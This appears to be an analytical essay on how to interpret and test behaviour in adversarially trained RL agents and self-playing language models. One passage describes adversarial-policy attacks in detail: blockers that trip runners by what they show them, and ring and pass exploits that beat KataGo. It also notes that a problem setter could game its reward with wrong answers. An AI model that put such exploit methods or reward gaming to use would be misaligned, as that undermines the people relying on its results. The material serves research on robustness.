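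Adversarial Surprise calls its two policies Explore and Control, names that suggest purposes. Renaming them Policy 1 and Policy 2 would not change the training procedure, so experiments have to show whether Policy 1 explores or Policy 2 controls anything. The same applies to "hider", "Alice" and "fort", and to "surprise", which does not refer to a feeling here.

Shevlin and Halina accept the use in AI of "memory" and "reinforcement", which have separate technical meanings, and of "learning" and "behaviour", which are broad enough to apply to machines. They ask for more care with what they call rich psychological concepts, including agency, awareness and theory of mind. Psychologists have argued for decades about what counts as evidence for these in animals, and anyone who applies them to a program without meeting similar standards will confuse both fields.

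They are also concerned about moral and legal consequences. The phrase "intrinsically motivated agents", which is common in this field, could lead a reader to think that the agents have desires or even moral responsibility. Finally, they worry that familiar words may hide what is new. "Box surfing" sounds like something people do, but it depended on a quirk of the simulator.

An older rule, known as Morgan's canon, comes from the study of animals. In the 1890s, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. This is a sensible default for claims about hiding, because observers are usually inclined to see the higher faculty.

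The canon is harder to apply to a neural network, because there is no agreed ranking of its processes from lower to higher. Suppose a hider gets out of sight in 1,000 different layouts. It could have learned 1,000 separate habits, or one rule, such as moving to a place that no straight line connects to a seeker. Each habit is simpler than the rule, but the rule is a much shorter explanation. The rule also requires only geometry, so a hider could follow it without any idea that seekers have minds. Plausible explanations often lie between the lean and rich readings.

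Morgan's canon is also a rule for what to assume when two explanations fit the evidence equally well. Preferring the lower one doesn't make it more likely to be true.

### The case for richer readings

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested judging such descriptions by how well they predict. In Freire and colleagues' summary of his view, we take the intentional stance when we treat a system as if it had beliefs, desires and goals, and for some systems this is the most effective way to predict and explain what they do. On this view, we can say a chess program wants to protect its queen without first finding a desire in its code.

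The hide-and-seek game with food shows why attributing a purpose can be useful. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a fort around the food, but the hiders walled in the seekers instead. A prediction that the hiders would try to keep the seekers away from the food would have been right, even though the researchers were wrong about how the hiders would do it.

This standard is easy to meet because training pushes every policy towards behaviour that earns reward, so any well-trained policy will look somewhat as if it wants the reward. A goal-based description should therefore get credit only for predictions that a simpler description would have missed, preferably in situations outside training. Freire and colleagues also separate "as-if" descriptions of goals from claims about understanding or consciousness, which need their own evidence.

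The primatologist Frans de Waal objected to lean readings on different grounds. He used the word "anthropodenial" for refusing to accept, before looking at any evidence, that animals might share human characteristics. His argument is strongest for apes. Humans and chimpanzees share a recent ancestor, so if they behave alike in similar circumstances, a shared cause is a simpler explanation than two separate ones.

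A neural network has no common ancestor with us, so the argument from descent doesn't apply. A weaker argument is that similar problems sometimes have similar solutions, and anything that has to stay out of sight needs some way to track where others can see. De Waal's complaint about the burden of proof still applies. "The agent is only repeating what was rewarded" is also a claim about how a policy works, and researchers who make it should be able to say what the agent would do differently if the claim were false.

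The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that sceptics often measure animals and machines against an exaggerated picture of human competence, a mistake he calls "anthropofabulation". For example, someone who shuts an office door against a noisy corridor may not have thought about who might open it later. A critic who says that Control doesn't really keep the noise out, because it has no idea who might open the door later, may be holding it to a standard that the person in the office doesn't meet either.

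The objection to the second premise also limits what a critic can claim. If people often hide or shut doors out of habit, such behaviour is poor evidence of understanding in an agent, and a critic can't use habit to distinguish the agent from people. A fair comparison would put people in the same grid world, with the same narrow view and the same few actions, and see whether they did any better. Control might still have only a habit, but we would know whether the task required more than habit from anyone.

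### Two explanations of the locked door

The simplest explanation of the locked door is that Control acquired a habit. During training, episodes in which Control happened to shut the door from inside the dark room had lower total surprise, so the algorithm made that action more likely whenever the agent was in the dark room with the door open. The policy doesn't need to represent Explore or what will happen after Control's turn.

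According to the rich explanation, Control shuts the door to keep the agent from ending up back in the noise, which it expects to happen otherwise.

Both explanations predict that Control will shut the door in its first turn, so the recordings that Fickinger and colleagues describe can't show which is right. But Control also has the last turn of the episode, after which nothing will take the agent out of the dark room. If Control shuts the door because of what comes next, it should do so much less often in its last turn. If it has a habit linked to open doors and dark rooms, it should shut the door about as often as before. Control could tell the two turns apart, since its input includes the step number.

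A fair comparison counts only turns in which the agent enters the dark room through an open door. The rate should stay above zero under either explanation, because noise visible through the doorway raises surprise in both turns, and by the last turn the density model may have come to expect a shut door. Researchers therefore need to judge between the explanations by how far the rate drops.

Suppose somebody initially gives the rich explanation a 10% chance. They think a large drop is 80% likely if that explanation is right and 20% likely if Control has only a habit. After seeing a large drop, they should raise the probability to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. If the rate hardly changes, they should lower it to about 3%. If they see Control shut the door in its first turn, which is equally likely under both explanations, they should leave it at 10%.

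Even a large drop would not show that Control represents another policy taking over its body. The network might have learned only that an open door tends to precede a low reward early in an episode but not late in one. That would still be more than a fixed habit, because the behaviour would depend on what it achieves. Testing whether Control could also keep the noise out in an unfamiliar way would require an experiment that changes the environment.

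### Three meanings of "meaningful"

"Meaningful" can mean that a behaviour is useful, that people can easily understand it, or that it reflects the agent's own purpose. Fickinger and colleagues use the word often, and write of their Atari results that "obtaining higher reward indicates the agent has learned meaningful behaviors". A high score is at most evidence that a behaviour is useful in that game. The Freeway policy that always moves up scores well and is easy to understand, but it can't be avoiding cars on purpose, because it ignores the screen.

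A behaviour can be useful for later tasks even if it doesn't look like anything recognisable. Bansal and colleagues tested a sumo-trained humanoid in simulated wind, with no opponent. In the weakest wind they tested, it stayed up for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for a humanoid trained only to walk. In the strongest, the averages were 123 and 95. This is good evidence that contest training improved its balance, which is useful however we describe what the wrestler was trying to do.

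Whether people can understand a behaviour depends on the people as well as the agent. Baker and colleagues say that competition produces behaviour that humans can interpret more easily than that of agents rewarded for novelty. Rater agreement can test that claim, but raters who all recognise a feint agree only on what the behaviour looks like. They could agree just as well about Heider and Simmel's animated triangles, which have no intentions. Useful behaviour can also look pointless, as did the air hockey codes of Rho and colleagues when viewed one at a time, though they were useful in quick succession.

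Closing the door in the two-room world is easy for people to understand. The Atari and Doom scores can't show that closing the door is useful elsewhere or that Control does it for a purpose, because they come from policies that Fickinger and colleagues trained separately in those games.

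## Testing what a behaviour means

Control would shut the door in its first turn whether it was only following a fixed habit or keeping out noise that would otherwise return later. To tell such explanations apart, researchers need a situation in which each would lead to different behaviour. They can give the agent a new task, pair it with an unfamiliar opponent, change one feature of a familiar situation, or examine the network itself.

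Counting how often a behaviour occurs is enough to show that it is regular. These tests are needed to support the stronger claims that an agent can achieve the same result in a new way, or that its behaviour comes from a general competence.

### Five new tasks for the hide-and-seek agents

A transfer test measures whether training on one task helps with another. If it does, the agent has learned something useful outside the original contest, though the test may not show what. Baker and colleagues designed five of these tests, which they call intelligence tests, for agents trained on hide-and-seek.

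| Test | What the agent had to do |
|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes move left or right behind walls, then say how many went each way |
| Lock and return | Find a box in a set of six rooms, lock it and go back to the starting point |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it had to discover, using ramps to get between three rooms |
| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites |
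| Shelter construction | Build a shelter of boxes around a cylinder |

The first three tests were meant to measure memory and the understanding that hidden objects still exist, and the last two to measure skill in handling objects. The agent was alone in all five. For most of the tests, the researchers replaced the weights in the last layer of its network with random numbers and then trained the network on the new task. For object counting, they froze the policy and trained only a small extra network to read the answer from the policy's memory.

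"Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula" compared the hide-and-seek agents with two baselines. One started from random weights, to show whether earlier training helped at all. The other had trained without opponents, with a reward for reaching rarely visited states, to show whether hide-and-seek helped more than other experience in a similar world.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both baselines at lock and return, sequential lock and construction from blueprint. They did slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agents at object counting. At shelter construction, they learned slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch but reached the same final reward.

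Baker and colleagues call the differences "not drastic" and believe that the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse easily. They suggest that the agents succeeded in three tests by reusing general features of the network, while the other two tests would have required reusing specific skills. This is a conjecture, and the tests don't fit the distinction cleanly, because sequential lock requires an agent to use two skills from hide-and-seek, locking boxes and using ramps.

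Comparing policies from the six stages of training is more informative. At the two construction tests, a policy from the first stage, before any agent had used a tool, did about as well as the later ones. If the ability to build shelters had carried over, the later policies should have done better. At lock and return, performance improved with every stage, and the last policy did 20% better than the first. At object counting, the first-stage policy did much better than every baseline and every later stage. The result of a transfer test can therefore depend heavily on which checkpoint researchers choose.

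A failed transfer test doesn't prove that the agent lacks the skill. In the shelter-construction test, the new last layer had to learn which actions to take, even if the rest of the network still contained everything needed to build a shelter. Training on the new task might also have overwritten the skill before the agent could use it. In the original game, the hiders built shelters for themselves before seekers arrived, whereas the test had no seekers and required a shelter around something else.

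Tests without retraining avoid some of these problems. Baker and colleagues trained their agents with at most three hiders and always two ramps, then put them into games with four to six hiders, or three or four ramps. The hiders' reward fell only gradually, which suggests some flexibility. But the same network also controlled the seekers, so if extra ramps made the seekers play worse, the hiders' reward could have held up even if the hiders ignored those ramps. Counting how many ramps the hiders locked would help to settle this.

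Successful transfer may also have little to do with competition. The sumo-trained humanoid from Bansal and colleagues stayed up longer in simulated wind than a humanoid trained to walk, but the walker was moving when the wind hit it. Some of the wrestler's advantage may have come from practice at standing rather than having an opponent. A better comparison would be a humanoid trained alone to stand while the simulator pushed it at random.

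### Opponents that play badly and win

A policy that does well against the opponents it trained with might have learned a general skill or only how to deal with those opponents. In one of Bansal and colleagues' games, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The blocker learned to raise its hand, and the runner eventually learned to duck. In sumo, wrestlers learned to knock opponents over with their heads. However, policies that trained for a very long time did well against particular opponents but not against opponents trained from other random seeds. Training three policies together made the humanoids more robust but made little difference to the four-legged robots.

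An opponent trained to find a policy's weaknesses is a harder test. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) froze the policies that Bansal and colleagues had released, so that they stopped learning, and trained new opponents against them. They call the frozen policy the victim and the new opponent the adversary. The victims had trained for at least 680 million steps, while each adversary trained for 20 million and was rewarded only for winning.

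In the runner-and-blocker game, the adversary never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent from the runner. They replaced the opponent's position in the runner's input with a fixed value typical of the start of a game.

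| | Ordinary blocker wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Runner can see its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Runner can't see its opponent | 78% | 1% |

The runner did much better against the ordinary blocker when it could see its opponent, so it had learned to respond usefully to what blockers do. But it did much better against the adversary when it couldn't see its opponent, so the adversary won almost entirely by affecting what the runner saw, and hardly ever by getting in the way.

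The adversary's strangeness alone doesn't explain this, because a blocker that moved at random and one that lay limp each won less than 1% of games. The runner could handle these unfamiliar opponents but not one optimised to disrupt it. Its ability to get past a blocker was real but far from general, since the optimised blocker could defeat it without ever getting up.

The limp opponent is also a useful baseline for the penalty shootout. Goalkeepers that moved at random or did nothing won between 30% and 50% of the games, presumably because the kickers often missed. A goalkeeper that wins half its games may therefore have learned little about defending.

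The attack didn't always work so well. In humanoid sumo, where falling over means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, which was less than ordinary opponents managed. Adversaries did worse still against four-legged wrestlers. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the adversary controls fewer of the numbers in the victim's input, 15 instead of 24. But four-legged robots are also harder to knock over, which could also explain the difference.

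Further training cut the original adversary's win rate against the runner to about 10%. A runner retrained only against that adversary forgot how to play against ordinary blockers, while one retrained against both kinds of opponent retained more of that skill. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these adversaries won at least as often as the first had. They lay flat and tripped the runners, so retraining may have made the runners harder to confuse from a distance.

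### A weakness in superhuman Go

Much stronger programs can also have such weaknesses. KataGo learned Go by self-play and is far better than any human. Before each move, it combines its network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against frozen copies of KataGo. Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did no search. The researchers easily fixed this weakness by adding a rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

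They then trained another adversary against the corrected program, which found a more interesting weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

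The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, enough for KataGo to play much better than the best humans. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

The adversary plays Go poorly enough that amateurs can beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. These results form a cycle, and Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top picture suggests that such cycles should become rare among very strong players. The picture may still describe programs that are all trained to play well, but training an opponent only to beat one of them can produce an exception.

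People can use the weakness too. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without computer help. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a huge advantage. A person couldn't do this by copying a fixed sequence of moves, so the ring strategy must be fairly general.

KataGo's record is excellent evidence that it plays well against people and programs that play good Go. It doesn't show that KataGo can judge the safety of every group of stones, including groups that most amateurs would judge correctly.

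Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The table shows how new adversaries did against each.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| KataGo's official training included positions with rings | One new adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network (4,096 visits), and another won 56% against the May 2024 network (65,536 visits) |
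| KataGo and an adversary trained against each other for nine rounds | The last adversary won 42% of games (65,536 visits), and a separately trained one won 81% (512 visits) |
| A different type of network, called a vision transformer, replaced the usual one | Ring attacks still worked |

*Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the 65% in the first row fell to 27% when the December 2023 network used 65,536 visits. Another adversary won 91% of games against that network at 512 visits without using a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones, then exploited a rule that forbids repeating an earlier position.

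The third defence tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, ring attacks also work against several other leading Go programs, all of which use convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. Since a program with a vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play training is the cause. An agent whose opponent always judges positions the same way it does may never have its mistakes punished.

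These defences also help show whether a network learns a rule or many separate habits. In the nine rounds of training, each new version of KataGo learned to beat the adversary it faced, but a new adversary could win with a ring of a different size or with different stones inside it. Humans find these differences subtle and defend against all the variants about equally well. KataGo appears to have learned something closer to responses to particular kinds of ring than a general rule for counting a ring's empty points. The training may still have produced a partial rule, since Tseng and colleagues found the final version harder to attack when it searched more.

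According to the website, defending against any fixed attack was quick and easy. A fixed set of test opponents is therefore a poor way to check a policy that has already trained against them. Researchers need to train a new adversary against the final version. If the adversary wins, the policy has a weakness, but a failure doesn't rule one out, because the adversary may not have trained for long enough.

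By late 2025, researchers were still citing the KataGo attack as a leading example of weakness in a strong agent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts it with MADRID, which searches for game settings where a trained agent performs badly, without needing to train an adversary. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results can't show whether networks from 2025 or 2026 have the same weakness.

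### Changing one thing at a time

A new opponent differs from the old one in many ways, so it can be hard to tell which difference mattered. A more precise test changes only one feature of a familiar situation.

Moving an object can show whether the agent responds to where the object is. When Bansal and colleagues always put the ball in the same place, their kickers learned to kick it from that position and did badly when it was placed elsewhere. A video of the original game would not reveal this, because a kicker that had memorised a run-up would look just like one that was watching the ball. Randomising the positions of the ball and the players from the start prevented the kickers from learning, so the researchers increased the randomness gradually.

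Blocking an agent's usual way of reaching a goal tests whether its behaviour is flexible. Baker and colleagues' food-protection game, in which the hiders walled the seekers into a corner, comes close to such a test. In another version, the researchers penalised the hiders throughout the episode for being near the walls. The hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner instead.

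The hiders achieved the same result by a different method, but only after a new training run that took about twice as long. This shows that hiders can learn another method through training, but not whether a trained hider can find one without more training. To test this, researchers could disable the lock on the ramps for a few episodes of ordinary hide-and-seek. A flexible hider might pull the ramps into its shelter or block the way to them with boxes, while one with a fixed habit would drag them to the edge and try to lock them as usual.

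Researchers can test whether a behaviour depends on what it achieves by removing the reason for it. For example, they could put the hiders in a game without seekers and see whether the hiders still build shelters. The agent must be able to detect the change, because even a human player would be wise to hide at first from seekers that were secretly unable to move.

These tests can also check explanations that researchers infer from a network's internal workings. Baker and colleagues' agents use attention, a mechanism that weights each object when combining information about them. Suppose a hider's network gives a large weight to a seeker just before the hider runs behind a wall. A researcher might conclude that the hider ran because of the seeker. If that is correct, moving the seeker to the other side should usually send the hider to a different wall. If the hider runs to the same wall as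 before, the seeker's position did not determine its choice, despite the large weight.

Almost any change makes the situation less familiar, and the agent might fail for that reason alone. Researchers should therefore also make a change of similar size that shouldn't matter, such as moving a box far from the hider's route. Gleave and colleagues' random and limp blockers served a similar purpose by showing that the runner didn't fall over whenever its opponent behaved oddly.

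### Looking inside the network

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some fact about the world from a network's activations, which are the numbers its units produce while it runs. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that fact. Probing checkpoints saved during training can show when the information becomes available.

Baker and colleagues tested counting with a kind of probe. They froze the policy and trained a small network to read the number of boxes from the policy's memory. They used a policy with random weights as the baseline. A baseline is needed because even an untrained network passes on much of its input, and a probe can learn to extract facts from it.

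Suppose a probe of a hider's network predicts whether a seeker has the hider in view with 92% accuracy. If hiders are out of view 85% of the time, always predicting "out of view" would be 85% accurate. If a probe of an untrained network is 90% accurate, training the hider has added only 2 percentage points.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the policy uses the information. In the door world, Control receives the current step number as input, so a probe could probably read from Control's network how soon Explore's turn will start. But whether Control shuts the door might not depend on the step number.

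One way to check whether a network uses what a probe finds is to look for situations where the probe is wrong. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes such a test for a model that generates the moves of a board game. A probe reads the board position from the model's activations, and an attacker chooses legal moves that make this reading as inaccurate as possible. If the model relies on the position the probe reads, it should then be more likely to make an illegal move.

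The paper compares this attacker with one that chooses random legal moves and one that chooses moves to which the model assigns low probability. The second comparison is particularly useful because moves that confuse the probe may also be unusual, and a model might make mistakes in unusual games whether or not it uses the information the probe reads.

Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activations on two positions that differed by a single stone. In one, KataGo's stones formed a complete ring, and in the other the ring was broken. The activations were similar in layer 25 but differed strongly in layer 26, mostly in a few channels (sets of units that detect the same pattern across the board). The activations of the original KataGo and a version trained to resist ring attacks differed in a similar way.

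This suggests that those channels are involved in the weakness, but it doesn't prove that they cause it. To test this, researchers could show KataGo the complete ring and replace only the activations in those channels with the values from the broken ring. If KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning became much more accurate, and replacing other channels made little difference, that would be much stronger evidence that the channels cause the weakness.

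Results from Gleave and colleagues show why such a check is needed. The researchers built a statistical model of the victim's activations during games against an ordinary opponent. The adversary produced activations that were very unlikely under this model. Opponents that moved at random produced activations that were almost as unlikely, yet they hardly ever won in the runner-and-blocker game, so unusual activations can't fully explain why the victim failed against the adversary.

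The same approach could test whether an agent plans. A planning agent represents its future actions, and this representation guides what it does. Suppose a hider can reach its shelter through a left or a right passage, and a probe can predict which one it will take before it sets off. That alone is weak evidence of planning, because the prediction could reflect a habit, such as always taking the nearer passage.

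Researchers could replace the activations that indicate "left" with those that indicate "right", while leaving the hider's surroundings unchanged. If the hider then went right in 80% of episodes, but in only 10% after a random change of the same size, this would be strong evidence that the activations help determine the route. To find out whether they also reflect the route's likely consequences, researchers could block the left passage at its far end, where the hider can see it. If the hider plans, the probe's prediction should change to "right" before the hider moves.

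### Four tests for the locked door

Similar methods could test three explanations for why Control shuts the door in the two-room world. Control may have a habit of shutting open doors in dark rooms, or it may be shutting out noise that it can currently see. The richest explanation is that it shuts the door to prevent a later return to the noise.

Researchers could take trained Control policies from ten seeds and put each in the dark room, just inside the open door, at step 20 of the episode, when Control has 12 steps left in its first turn. Each test would change one thing and compare 100 changed episodes with 100 unchanged ones.

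| Change | Habit | Shutting out visible noise | Preventing a later return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the step number in Control's input to 84, in its last turn | Still shuts the door | Still shuts the door | Shuts it much less often |
| Hide the noise behind a bend outside the door | Still shuts the door | Shuts it much less often | Still shuts the door |
| Give the quiet room an unfamiliar colour | Shuts it less often | Still shuts the door | Still shuts the door |
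| Jam the door open | Keeps trying to shut it | Moves until the noise is out of view | Goes as far from the door as possible |

The first test is better than comparing Control's real first and last turns, because the density model changes over an episode. In the test, Control would receive the same density model and recent observations in both conditions, and only the step number would differ. As a check, the researchers could change the step number from 20 to 18, which should make little difference under any of the explanations.

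In the second test, Control should spend at least four steps out of sight of the noise before the count begins, because its input includes its last four observations. In the third, the density model should have time to adapt to the new colour, so that the room itself is no longer surprising. This test can rule out only a habit that depends on the room being dark, since a habit of shutting any open door would persist after the colour change.

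The fourth test is the only one that requires a different behaviour. If the door won't close, Control can still make Explore's task harder by going to the far end of the dark room, since Explore has only 32 steps to get the agent out and away. Researchers would have to compare this with what Control does after it shuts the door. If Control always goes to the far end, going there when the door is jammed doesn't show that it is responding to the jam.

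Suppose someone starts with a 60% probability for the habit, 30% for visible noise and 10% for prevention. They also assume that the tests are independent and that the true explanation's prediction has an 80% chance of matching the result of any one test. If all four results match the last column, the probability of prevention rises from 10% to about 88%. Most of the remaining probability goes to the habit. An explanation outside the list could still be better than all three.

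If Control passes the first three tests but doesn't go to the far end when the door jams, the probability that it shuts the door to prevent a return to the noise is only about 31%. That is probably too low, because Control might shut the door for that reason without ever having learned another way to prevent a return. If the person had given a Control that shuts the door for that reason only a 50% chance of passing the fourth test, the probability would be about 53%.

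The researchers should also run the tests on a surprise minimiser that trained alone in the same world, provided it too learns to shut the door. That agent never had an Explore policy to take it back to the noise, so if its results also matched the last column, the threat from Explore could not have produced them.

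## Language models trained against each other

Control started from random weights, so whatever made it shut the door must have come from its training. Before a language model is trained against another, it has already been trained on a huge amount of human text, including accounts of games, tricks and experiments. If it shows a new skill afterwards, the contest may have produced the skill or only brought out one the model already had.

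Contests between language models take two main forms. In one, a setter writes problems and a solver answers them, much like Alice and Bob in asymmetric self-play. In the other, two copies of a model play a game that only one can win.

### A model that sets its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model play both setter and solver. The problems concern short Python programs. Each consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to work out a missing part. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. One round goes as follows:

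1. The setter reads a few earlier problems and writes a new program with an input. For the third type of problem, it writes new inputs for an existing program, along with a hint.
2. Python runs the program and records the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs when run twice.
3. The solver attempts the problem several times, and the setter's reward depends on how often it succeeds.
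4. The solver is rewarded for correct answers, which Python checks.
5. The training algorithm updates the shared network from both roles, comparing each reward with the average for the same role and type of problem.

The setter's reward is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, except that the reward is 0 when *r* is 0 or 1. Two later systems, from *Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) and *Self-Play Meets Skill Evolution* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026), use a similar loop with different rewards. The table shows each setter's reward for a valid problem.

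| Solver's successes in 5 attempts | Zhao and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Penalty |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | Penalty |

The first setter gets the most reward for problems the solver rarely gets right, and the other two get the most for problems it gets right about half the time. None of them is rewarded for a problem the solver never solves, so these contests are only partly adversarial. A setter could still make a problem look hard by giving it a wrong answer. For tool-use problems, Huang and colleagues therefore also require the solver's most common answer to match the setter's.

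After training, Zhao and colleagues tested their models on standard coding and mathematics problems written by people. These are the average scores.

| Starting model | Coding, before | Coding, after | Maths, before | Maths, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 | 55.2 | 27.5 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |

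The gains in mathematics are striking because the models practised only on Python problems. Some of the tests are small, though. AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 problems a year, and the 7B coding model went from two correct answers to six on the 2024 problems and from one to three on the 2025 problems.

### Playing a game in words

A zero-sum game needs no problem setter or list of correct answers. Huang and colleagues mention SPIRAL and MARSHAL, two 2025 systems that get their feedback from game simulators. In such a game, the simulator describes the position in words, and the copy of the model whose turn it is writes out its reasoning and a move. The simulator checks that the move is legal and gives the new position to the other copy. At the end, the winner gets a positive reward and the loser an equally large negative one.

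A poker game with three cards shows what a model might learn this way. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives a jack, a queen or a king. Suppose one player then bets another chip, and the opponent holds the queen. Calling the bet costs one chip and wins three if the first player is bluffing with the jack, so calling is profitable when the chance of a bluff is above 25%. If the first player bets with every jack and every king, that chance is 50%, and calling gains one chip on average. Once the opponent learns to call, bluffing loses chips and the first player should stop. Calling then loses chips too, so the opponent should start folding, which makes bluffing profitable again.

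This is an autocurriculum, and as in rock-paper-scissors, the players may cycle through strategies without improving overall. A model that works out such odds in writing might also get better at probability problems outside the game. Wins against copies of itself can't show whether it has improved there, so this kind of training needs outside tests as much as the setter and solver do.

### Skills as entries in a library

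Some newer systems keep a written library of "skills", which makes skills look easy to count. In *Skill Self-Play*, the library helps the setter, and the solver never sees it. Each entry describes a type of problem and contains rules for writing one, hints, an example and a program that checks the result. After each round, the system revises entries that led to faulty problems, retires those whose problems have become too easy, and writes new ones based on successful problems that the setter produced without the library.

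One entry covers booking a table at a restaurant the user has already found. The solver reads a conversation and has to call the booking tool with the right restaurant, date, time and number of guests.

In a run with a small Qwen3 model, the number of active entries, meaning those that had produced at least one accepted problem, rose to 86 over five rounds. Huang and colleagues also report 46 "effective" skills, using the formula

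$$N_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big)$$

where $p_j$ is the share of accepted problems that came from entry *j*. Ding used the same formula to count an agent's effective options in badminton. If four entries each supply 25% of the problems, the result is 4. If one supplies 70% and the others 10% each, the sum gives an entropy of 0.25 + 3 × 0.23 = 0.94, and exp(0.94) is about 2.6. The formula thus gives little weight to entries that the system hardly uses.

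Huang and colleagues' restaurant entry had produced 74 usable problems, while their entry about scheduling meetings had produced 1,102. If these two made up the whole library, the effective number would be only about 1.3.

The formula treats every entry as distinct, even if two describe the same type of problem. Suppose a library has two entries, each supplying half of the problems, so the effective number is 2. If someone copies one entry under a new name and splits its problems equally between the two versions, the effective number rises to about 2.8, although the problems haven't changed. Huang and colleagues reject new entries whose wording is too close to an existing one, but two differently worded entries could still describe the same type of problem.

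The library also grew by design. For tool use, it started with 15 entries and the system had to add at least 20 after each round, so by the fifth round it had acquired at least 95, including any it had since retired. The setter did use many of them, since 86 became active, but this doesn't show that the solver had learned 86 skills.

An entry's name doesn't show how reliably the solver succeeds, so a named entry doesn't count as a skill in the sense used here. The entries' records are a better guide to skill. The solver's average success rate was 57% on restaurant bookings and 70% on meetings, so neither would meet an 80% threshold. The setter's reward favours problems that the solver gets right about half the time, and the system retires an entry once its problems become too easy. The number of active entries therefore reflects what the solver is still practising more than what it has mastered.

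To count skills from the entries, researchers could save a fixed set of new problems for each entry, including retired entries, and test every checkpoint on it. A skill would count as acquired when the solver's success rate passed a stated threshold. The starting model should take the same tests, since it may already pass some of them.

### A count that rises and falls

Fu and colleagues trained agents to answer questions using a search engine, and gave the library to the solver instead of the setter. The setter receives an answer from a supplied list of 50,000 and must write a question that leads to it. Before searching, the solver reads the three library entries most similar to the question. When the solver fails a question of suitable difficulty, another model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, may write an entry about what went wrong and what to search for next time. The library began with 157 entries,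 15 of them written by people.

During training, the number of active entries, meaning those the solver had retrieved at least once, rose and then fell. Because it counts only retrieved entries, this number isn't comparable with Huang and colleagues' 86. The system rejects near-copies of existing entries. It also removes any entry, except the protected starting ones, that has been retrieved at least three times and has accompanied more wrong answers than right ones. The fall therefore doesn't mean that the agent forgot anything. Fu and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the memory refines itself.

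That may be partly true, but the removal rule can also discard good entries. Suppose an entry raises the solver's success rate on a hard type of question from 10% to 40%. After three retrievals with one answer each, there is a 65% chance that at least two answers were wrong and the system deletes the entry. An entry that has no effect but is usually retrieved for easy questions will probably survive. A fair measure would compare answers to the same questions with and without the entry.

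Fu and colleagues did make this comparison for the whole library. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of questions not used in training.

| Starting model | Self-play without a library | Trained with a library, tested without it | Trained and tested with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.7 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3 | 58.5 | 59.5 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary self-play remained when the researchers removed the library. What the agents had learned from using it was by then mostly in their weights, so it can't be measured by counting the library's entries. The further gains of 0.5 and 1.0 points from using the library during the test could be due to chance, since each average has a sampling error of about one point.

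### What the model could do before

A pretrained model may already have a behaviour that seems to emerge during adversarial training. Suppose a model checks its own work in 2% of its answers before training and in 60% afterwards. Someone who reads 20 answers from the untrained model has a 67% chance of seeing no checks, and might conclude that training created the behaviour. With 200 answers, the chance of missing it falls to about 2%.

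Some of the largest reported gains probably come from bringing out abilities the model already had. In *Skill Self-Play*, the accuracy of Ministral-3-8B on one set of Python tool calls rose from 16.4% to 90.8%. Huang and colleagues attribute the low starting score to the model's failure to follow the required format. A model that can choose the right tool but writes the call incorrectly will score low, but it has much less to learn than a model that can't choose the right tool.

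In *Absolute Zero*, the plain Qwen2.5-7B model scored 27.5 in mathematics before self-play and 38.4 after it. The version its developers had trained to follow instructions scored 37.0. Perhaps the plain model already knew much of the mathematics but was poor at producing finished answers. These scores aren't enough to tell, because the developers' training may also have taught the model new mathematics.

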